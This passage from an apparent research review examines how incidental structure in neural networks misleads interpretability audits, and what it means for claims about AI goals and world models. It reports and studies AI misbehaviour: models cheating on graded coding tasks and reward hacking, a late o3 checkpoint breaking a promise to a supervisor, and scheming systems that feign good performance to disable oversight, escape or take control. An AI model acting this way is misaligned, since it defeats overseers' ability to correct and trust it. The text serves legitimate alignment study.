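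Another check is whether patching puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a toy circuit in which a patch flips the decision by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The patch no longer flips the decision when the patched activity is kept within the natural range. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates a similar check by measuring how far patched activity is from the average of ordinary runs and flagging anything beyond a threshold.

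In Makelov and colleagues' account, the dormant direction is incidental, a side effect of the many directions available. But the additive rule applies to any two parts that push the output in opposite directions. If training had selected both parts, perhaps because each limits the other's effect, copying only one would also exaggerate its importance.

### Layers that make up for a missing one

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

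The total effect should usually be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also disrupts everything that depends on it. In most layers it was smaller. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before and made up part of the loss. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In one common approximation,

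change in output ≈ −(direct effect) + (self-repair)

If a layer contributes 3 directly to the output and removing it lowers the output by only 1, the other layers have made up the remaining 2. An auditor who relied on ablation alone would underestimate the layer's direct contribution by two thirds. In Saphra's example of a leftover attention head, ablation does the opposite and makes a useless part look important.

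Some training methods randomly disable parts of the network, which would reward it for developing backups. McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without such methods, so its ability to compensate for disabled parts needed another explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on to repair the damage. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength *λ* of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later unit supported the verdict:

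*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

Here "own" is the unit's support for the verdict when the signal is absent, and *γ* is a fixed coefficient. Suppose own is 1 and *γ* is −2. At normal signal strength, the unit contributes −1 and opposes the verdict. Removing the signal changes its contribution to +1, which supports the verdict. The unit then looks like a backup that has just started working, although its coefficient never changed.

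A real backup would have stayed level until the signal became weak and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues found approximately straight lines for 68 of the 81 units they examined, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate ones, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. But in GPT-2 Small, on the task of supplying a name, seven of the ten attention heads they could test showed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

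*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in one vision model with random disturbances of the same size. It found that compensation in that model depended on what the missing part had computed, and so wasn't a general reaction to disturbance.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair may be a by-product of counterweights that training selected for the ordinary work they do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) offers a little support. When researchers trained a model further on supplying names, compensation for one attention head increased, even though ordinary training of this kind doesn't reward a model for coping with damage. One head is weak evidence, and nobody has shown what the counterweights are for. Whether or not self-repair is a by-product, the auditor's error comes from how parts interact, and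 parts that training selected can interact this way too.

### How far better methods fix these errors

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these are all faults of method. Researchers could compare their results with random baselines, repeat their experiments with several seeds and test them on different kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for claims about circuits: patching a circuit should restore the behavior, ablating it should destroy the behavior, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

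Random baselines fix the error that Heap and colleagues exposed. If features from an untrained network score just as well, the score is no evidence of learning. But these baselines don't show whether the network still uses what it learned. Class-selective neurons became common only through training, so they would stand out against an untrained network, but an auditor would still be wrong to think that those in the early layers matter much. To catch that error, an auditor needs to ablate the neurons, and ablating one part at a time may not be enough because other parts can compensate, which is called self-repair.

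Repeating an analysis with several autoencoder seeds shows which features depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several runs to build more stable autoencoders that reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as ordinary ones. But even when runs agree, if each captures mainly common features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, they can all miss the same rare one.

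Training a network from several random seeds can show which findings carry over to other networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions in the network were less consistent. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing seeds in this way treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. That makes sense for studying language models in general, but an auditor is usually responsible for one network, and incidental structure found only in that network can still cause harm.

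Of these remedies, only tests on different inputs can show whether a dormant or leftover structure ever affects behavior. Checks for unnatural activity can't replace them, because "natural" means whatever appeared in the researcher's sample. A patch that activates a silent pathway misrepresents how the network handles the sampled prompts, but it also shows that the pathway exists and can change the output. A prompt outside the sample might activate it too, so an auditor who dismisses the result as an artifact could miss an early sign of a real failure.

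## Which claims about an AI's goals are weakened

Many arguments about dangerous AI use how developers train a system to predict what it will try to achieve. In the sense these arguments need, a system has a goal if it adjusts its behavior to bring about some outcome in many different situations. Gradient descent makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but pursuing a goal is only one way a network can come to produce them. Incidental structure therefore weakens some of these arguments but not others.

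### From the training objective to the goal

A system trained on an objective does not necessarily pursue that objective. The best-known example involves no incidental structure. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that earned its reward in a video game by collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent on new inputs but pursues a goal nobody intended.

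The coin was at the right end of every training level, so running right always earned the reward and training selected that habit. An auditor who had traced the habit to selection would have had no reason to trust it on new levels, because the goal was underspecified: the training levels never separated reaching the coin from reaching the right end.

Incidental structure gives the assumption another way to fail, because training can also spread traits that do nothing to earn reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let *T* be the average of *s* over the model's answers. Let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. If each answer keeps its score, then

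Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Training makes a trait more common if the answers it reinforces tend to show that trait, and less common if they tend not to. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and half sound confident. Correct answers are more likely to sound confident, so 40% of all answers are both correct and confident, while 10% are wrong and confident. Training rewards only correctness, and one step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. The share of confident answers rises from 0.50 to 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.56, even though confidence was not rewarded.

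Soubki and colleagues checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended on a hidden quality of the answer. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward, which makes it a by-product in the strict sense. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

Their language model experiment is less clear-cut. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. But with four options, guessing is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gets more reward by copying a suggestion that is right half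 the time. Training probably selected for copying, even though the researchers didn't intend to reward it.

Goals can also be left over from earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve trained on a single object. The other 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then for another 3 million, usually on a different object. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first.

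The agents kept some preference for the shape and color of their first object, even when the second stage no longer rewarded either. Earlier preferences also interfered with learning new ones. For example, an agent trained on a black cross and then on a red cross learned to value red much less than it would have if its first object had not been a cross. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

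A preference that survives in this way is the counterpart of a vestigial circuit, and it still affects the agent's choices in new mazes. Knowing the sequence of stages might reveal it, even though knowing the final objective wouldn't. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from that sequence alone, and it also worked for types of sequence they hadn't fitted it to. This supports the earlier case for training records, at least for small agents in mazes.

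The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes an experiment by Chloe Li's team in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team gave one language model documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and gave an identical model documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. Both models then received the same training to prefer those cheeses. The first model later took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The shared cheese training can't by itself explain what either model came to value.

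### One goal or a patchwork

A more ambitious claim is that training favors coherent goals, so a capable system will have one. The reasoning is that a system with a single goal can work out what to do in each new situation, while a system without one has to learn a separate habit for each. Incidental structure weakens this claim because there is no reason to expect by-products and leftovers of training to fit together. A collection of habits can also earn as much reward as a single goal on the training tasks.

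Some safety researchers use a "behavioral selection model", which predicts that a pattern of thinking will become influential if it leads to actions that cause training to keep it. The model also accounts for how likely the pattern was to begin with. Several very different motives meet the condition. A reward-seeker wants a high score for its own sake. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later. A third system has only a set of narrower motives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, each of which happened to earn reward.

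All three might cheat on a coding test if cheating raised the score, so an auditor who saw only the cheating couldn't tell them apart. They would probably differ more in deployment:

| Motive | Why it scores well in training | What it would tend to do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high score is what it wants | Look for new ways to get a high score, possibly by interfering with the grading |
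| Scheming | A high score gets it deployed, where it can gain power | Disable oversight, influence how later models turn out, or take control |
| Patchwork of narrower motives | Each motive worked on the training tasks | Repeat familiar habits, including harmful ones, without a long-term plan |

A patchwork can do a lot of damage, but it is less likely to carry out a strategy unlike anything in training. It therefore matters in practice how often training produces a patchwork rather than something more unified.

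The behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change after training. A system that reflects on its aims could revise them, and systems that share memories or talk to each other could pick up motives from one another. Culture has strongly shaped human motives, as has natural selection. A system that ends training with a patchwork of motives might therefore become more coherent later, though through a different process from the one the claim describes.

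*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should win. Let *p* be the probability that a system reasons about how to get reward on a given task. Let *R*₁ be its average reward when it does, and *R*₂ its average reward when it relies on ordinary habits. The expected reward is

*p* · *R*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *R*₂

so increasing *p* helps in proportion to *R*₁ − *R*₂. If *R*₁ is 0.7 and *R*₂ is 0.5, raising *p* by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the expected reward. But training also improves the habits. Once *R*₂ reaches 0.7, there is nothing more to gain from reasoning about reward, and *p* stops rising.

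On a single task, the result depends on whether reward-seeking or habits improve faster. With many tasks, reward-seeking has an advantage if it carries over from one task to another and habits don't. The essay's hypothesis is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking needs more variety to dominate when it is rarer at the start.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

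These results give the coherence claim some support, since task variety favors general strategies, and a general strategy is more like a single goal than a patchwork is. But reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy. Trying to do what the user intends also works across tasks, and it earns just as much reward except where the grader makes mistakes. Those mistakes therefore influence which general strategy training favors.

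### What experiments have found so far

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developer's wishes behave the same when the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction the documents say the grader rewards, the more the model is seeking reward.

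Højmark and colleagues included the opposing party because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preferences, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. They checked the finished method on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Each of these had learned to please the grader, the user or the developer. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

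They then applied the method to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
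|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late model believed the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Almost all the change came from the other copy, which became honest once it believed honesty earned reward. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model much more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

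The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late model sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its choices between other parties changed less. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In another test on an open OpenAI model, extra training in cheating raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

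The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general motive that developers didn't intend, but weaker evidence that a capable system will have one coherent goal. They come from a single run and mostly from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. A model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task looks like its training.

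Anthropic found a split of this kind in a model it deliberately trained on badly designed tasks that often rewarded cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026). The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Its refusals became unreliable when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. It seems to have learned one way of acting for graded tasks and kept another for everything else.

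Other training has much broader effects. The same essay describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Narrow misbehavior can evidently change a model broadly or stay in the context where it developed, so training doesn't reliably produce one goal that applies everywhere.

Attempts to train good motives have had equally mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though advising a person is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. But training directly on cases like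 those in the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits.

OpenAI got a similarly broad effect by adding a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and cheating.

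However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two positions are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues saw both outcomes in one study. Developers can sometimes train a motive that carries over to new situations, but they can't assume from a better training score that it has.

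The maze agents provide different evidence about coherence. Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit a single ranking by giving every object a score. If object A has score *a* and object B has score *b*, the agent should prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

When *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the predicted chance that the agent chooses *a* is about 73%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

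Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between pairs of objects. Their coherence was itself a by-product, perhaps because an agent that responds to shapes and colors will treat similar objects alike. This result counts against the idea that systems are coherent only when training selects for coherence. It also gives little reason to think that a patchwork of preferences would be harmless, since an agent can consistently pursue a mix of preferences left over from two stages.

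### When a structure counts as a goal

An auditor might hope to find the goal inside the network instead of relying on this reasoning about training. Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5 comes close to doing so. Højmark and colleagues recount that probes showed the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for reward, and that this difference grew during training. Researchers then steered the model against its representation of the grader, which means they changed its activity along a chosen direction while it ran. This changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

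The steering result shows that the model was using the representation, which a probe alone could not establish. It does not show whether the model's goal was to please the grader. In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can think about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants, or act against it. A schemer would also need to represent the grader, and a model that was only trying to work out what the task required might need to as well.

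For example, suppose an auditor of the coin agent found a feature that became active as the agent approached the coin, and the agent stopped finishing levels when the auditor disabled that feature. In the training levels, the feature would also be active near the right end, so both findings would fit either goal. The auditor would have to move the coin to find out which goal the feature served.

Incidental structure could also mislead an auditor looking for a model's goals. Some attention heads in the bracket experiments predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, but worked against the rule on new strings. A structure that accompanies a goal could likewise work against it. Or there may be no single structure to find. Saying that a system has a motive describes a pattern in its behavior, and a patchwork of mechanisms could produce that pattern on every input the auditor has tried.

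Tracking a goal through training raises a separate problem because the score that the same answer receives can change. The full Price equation has a second term for this change. The term matters when researchers measure a trait from a network's internal activity, because a direction that represents honesty in one saved copy may have rotated by the next. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by freezing the layers that produced the activity they measured. An auditor examining a model that someone else has already trained can't do that, and might mistake a change in how the model represents a goal for a change in the goal.

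The claim that a structure is the system's goal therefore needs tests on inputs where the supposed goal and its rivals call for different actions. For example, if a grader representation produces reward-seeking, steering against it should shrink the 78-point difference that opposite beliefs about the grader made to the late o3 model. Once a structure passes such tests, its origin is no reason to dismiss it. The second stage of maze training didn't reward the agents' leftover preferences, but those preferences still affected where the agents went.

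### Scheming for almost any goal

Incidental origins do not weaken the claim that a schemer, a system that behaves well in training only to gain power later, could have almost any final goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) argues that performing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power. If it is, a very wide range of goals would motivate a system to perform well, because power helps with almost all of them. The goals that would lead a system to perform well without scheming are much more specific.

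If a system that wants to fill the galaxy with computers and one that wants to preserve a particular style of poetry both understand that developers will modify or discard a model that performs badly, both have a reason to give the answers that developers want. Their training behavior could be identical, so the reward can't favor either goal, and training would have selected the scheming but left the goal's content to chance.

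The argument already treats the content of the goal as incidental, so evidence that training leaves many accidental features in a network doesn't count against it. If anything, such evidence makes it easier to see where an arbitrary goal might come from. Carlsmith describes two routes. Training might produce a suitable long-term goal before the system understands its situation, and then reinforce that goal. Or the system might first learn how training works, after which giving it such a goal could be the easiest way for training to improve its score.

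Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, pursues goals coherently, and is trained with ordinary methods on varied, long-running tasks. Evidence that training produces patchworks affects how likely real systems are to pursue goals coherently, but it doesn't change the estimate for systems that do.

Carlsmith also gives several reasons to expect less scheming. One, which he credits to Katja Grace, depends on the goal's content being incidental. In the most common story, a schemer performs well so that training won't change its goal. But if every scheming goal produces the same behavior, the reward doesn't favor one over another, so the galaxy-filler's goal could drift toward some other long-term goal without changing its score. A system that expects its goal to drift anyway has less reason to protect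 it by scheming.

Drift matters less in other stories, where different AIs might cooperate, have similar values by default, or care about AIs gaining power whatever those AIs want. Carlsmith finds several of these stories more speculative, and some require more specific goals, which weakens the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to scheme. A schemer also has to expect that it will eventually get enough power to make waiting worthwhile.

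Training may also work against scheming directly. A schemer has to reason about how good performance serves its long-term goal and keep watching for a chance to escape. This extra work could lower its score compared with a system that just does the task. Before a system understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever that goal leads the system to sacrifice reward. Developers could increase these pressures by giving models less time to think, making them reason in text that people can read, and setting traps that look like opportunities to escape.

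Carlsmith warns that people who argue from the sheer number of scheming goals can go wrong by neglecting such pressures. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scheming goals outnumber the alternatives by 100 to 1, but the extra reasoning makes training 1,000 times less likely to produce each one. The odds would then be 10 to 1 against scheming. If the extra reasoning made no difference to training, the odds would stay at 100 to 1 in favor. Neither ratio is known, and finding out that a goal's content is incidental doesn't help to estimate them.

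## Which claims about world models are weakened

An auditor who knows a system's goals still needs to know what effects the system expects its actions to have. Here, a system has a world model if it contains the information needed to predict how its environment will change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists other uses of the term, including video generators and learned simulators. Several proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate predictive model, for example to check a plan before a system carries it out.

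People who say that an AI system has a world model may be making any of three claims:

- A system this competent must contain a model of its environment.
- A particular pattern that researchers have decoded from the network is that model.
- The model is good enough for the system to handle new tasks.

These claims need different evidence, and incidental structure doesn't threaten them equally.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

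The classic argument that competence requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, such as a thermostat. Let *S* be the state of the system it has to deal with (the weather outside), *R* its action, and *Z* the outcome (the temperature of the room). A fixed function *ψ* determines the outcome:

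*Z* = *ψ*(*R*, *S*)

The regulator sees *S* and chooses *R*. Conant and Ashby call it optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy

*H*(*Z*) = Σ P(*z*) · log₂(1/P(*z*))

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so *R* is a function of *S*.

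To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it always brought about whichever of the two is more common overall, the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one doesn't. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 post by Harwood, gives an example with three equally likely states. If the regulator tosses a coin between two actions in one of them, the outcomes have an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always taking the better action reduces it to zero.

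Conant and Ashby count the function from states to actions as a model of the system. This is a very weak notion of a model, because the function can be constant. If one action gives the best result in every state, a regulator that always takes it is optimal, and so it counts as a model of the system even though its action doesn't depend on the system's state. Harwood also repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The room's temperature has very low entropy, but the thermostat is useless.

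Conant and Ashby pointed out that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, although those regulators are unnecessarily complex. This exception matters for neural networks because gradient descent has no step that removes useless complexity.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) proposes a repair to the theorem. The regulator receives some information early and has to store what it will need before it receives one of many possible tasks. If it acts optimally, stores as little as possible and could face a rich enough variety of tasks, what it stores is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's possible states, given the early information.

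A trained network is unlikely to store as little as possible, but one half of Wentworth's proof doesn't require that. It shows that if two sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one possible task, an optimal regulator has to store something different for each. A network that stores more than it needs would therefore still contain the probabilities, but it could also contain a great deal else, so an auditor couldn't assume that everything in its memory was part of the model.

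*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original theorem's generality by changing what "model" means. It proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones. An auditor therefore can't conclude from this theorem that there is anything substantial to find in the weights.

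### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) get a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* by requiring the agent to handle many multi-step goals, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose at random.

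Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe its choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, and at most 0.03 if it can handle 500.

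The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a cup with probability 0.7. We ask the robot to try ten times and either succeed at most *r* times or succeed more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. When *r* is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a competent robot chooses "more than". When *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most". The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 + 0.5)/(10 + 1), or about 0.68. A less competent robot might switch at a slightly different point, which is why *δ* appears in the bound.

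The proof relies only on the agent's competence, not its architecture or training, so the theorem would apply even to a competent agent whose weights arose by coincidence. Evidence that networks contain many by-products and accidents therefore doesn't weaken the claim that a sufficiently competent agent contains a model of its environment.

However, "contains" means only that the agent's choices determine the model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves the model exists but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the model is or what form it takes. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table would look like a simulation of the environment.

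The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of things that matter for safety. With *n* = 500 and *δ* = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.002, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that observers can infer nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. An agent can also be optimal at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, though it might need to know this if the environment changed.

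### Models that cover only what the tasks test

Real agents don't succeed equally at all goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

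Later theorems explain why and relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is about what an agent's memory has to contain if the agent must work out the rules of its environment from experience.

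Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, needs only good average performance. In a bet where one option succeeds with probability 0.5 + *m* and the other with probability 0.5 − *m*, an agent that picks the wrong option with probability *w* falls short of the best possible success rate by the fraction

*δ* = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

If two options succeed 70% and 30% of the time, an agent that guesses between them loses 29% of the achievable success. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, it loses only 2%. An agent that performs well must therefore make the distinctions that have large effects on its tasks, but it can ignore the rest. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations when its goals never depend on the difference.

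Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and acts only on its current state and goal, any uniform guarantee will fail for some long enough goal. They therefore test one transition at a time. For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 50 and *δ* = 0.1, their bound on the error is 0.04, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. But their test takes the true probability as an input, so an auditor can only use it to check what an agent knows about parts of the world the auditor already understands.

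The claim that competence requires a model therefore holds only for what the agent has been shown to do competently. It gives an auditor no reason to expect an accurate model of situations that neither training nor testing has covered.

### Decoding a pattern and showing that the network uses it

Most researchers who look for world models train a probe to read some fact about the world from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, they may say that the network represents that fact. Incidental structure is a much bigger problem for the claim that the decoded pattern is the system's world model than for the claim that the fact can be decoded.

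In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that networks encode properties their task doesn't need. They studied models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, using training data in which a property such as the tense of the verb couldn't help with the answer. Probes could recover the property from the trained models anyway. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. In artificial tasks, probes scored well above chance even for properties that varied at random.

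A network doesn't have to discard information it has no use for. If the input contains a fact and later layers preserve most of the input, a probe may recover that fact from any of them, even if the network doesn't use it. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. As Richens and colleagues point out, a successful probe can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

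The best-known attempt to address this problem used the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. That alone was weak evidence that the network represented the board, because the moves so far determine the board and a powerful enough probe might work it out from them. But probes did much worse on an untrained network, which suggests that they relied mostly on what the network had learned in training.

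The researchers then edited the activity so that the probe read a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even for boards that can't occur in a real game. This is good evidence that the network used the pattern to choose moves.

Richens and colleagues object that inferring a world model from this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because an agent can respond consistently to such edits only if it already has a causal world model. This objection seems too strong for the Othello experiment, since the predictions could easily have stayed the same after the edits. A more serious limit is that the decoded board describes only the current state of the game, while a predictive world model also has to include how each move changes the board. Patching experiments have also shown that edits can switch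 on pathways a network doesn't normally use.

The edits show the same thing whether training selected the board representation or it arose by accident. Origin matters more when an auditor has only a probe, because a probe can decode a by-product just as well as a pattern the network relies on. The lack of a causal test seriously weakens the claim that a decoded pattern is the system's world model.

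### Good predictions without the law behind them

A network can also use a pattern that falls short of the world model researchers propose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this by fine-tuning a network (training it a little further) on many small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model. Each dataset leaves most cases open, so the network's predictions for those cases show which assumptions it brings to learning. A network that had learned Newton's laws should extrapolate in ways consistent with them.

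Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. After they fine-tuned it on forces, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described its predictions differed from one sample of solar systems to another. They concluded that it behaved as if it had learned shortcuts specific to its original task.

The result was similar for Othello. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got squares wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same legal next moves as the right one. The network had learned to track distinctions that affected its training task and was less reliable on the others, which is roughly what we would expect from Nayebi's theorem.

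These results don't contradict Richens and colleagues, because their theorem doesn't cover a network that predicts planets' paths and doesn't have to pursue varied goals. The shortcuts lowered the loss, so training presumably selected them. The results therefore don't show that incidental structure was at fault. The training task didn't separate the intended solution from an easier one, as with the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

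### The same training loss and very different abilities

Chance can also affect whether a world model is good enough for new tasks. The most direct evidence comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, in which Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, then taught each one the same new task.

The training data described an artificial world of 5,175 cities without giving their world coordinates. Each city appeared only as a string of characters in statements about geometric relations, such as the distance between two cities. To predict these statements well, a model had to build something like a map. Yang and Park also divided the cities into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world, and mixed the groups freely during pretraining, the first stage of training.

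The new task was to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. During fine-tuning, all four cities in a question came from the same group. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, so a model could do well only if its representation placed the groups correctly relative to each other. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

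The final pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band, but their scores on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored at least 0.30, and 216 scored no more than 0.205, a level that Yang and Park treat as no real generalization. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had seen in fine-tuning, with a median score of 0.89, so ordinary testing would not have shown the difference.

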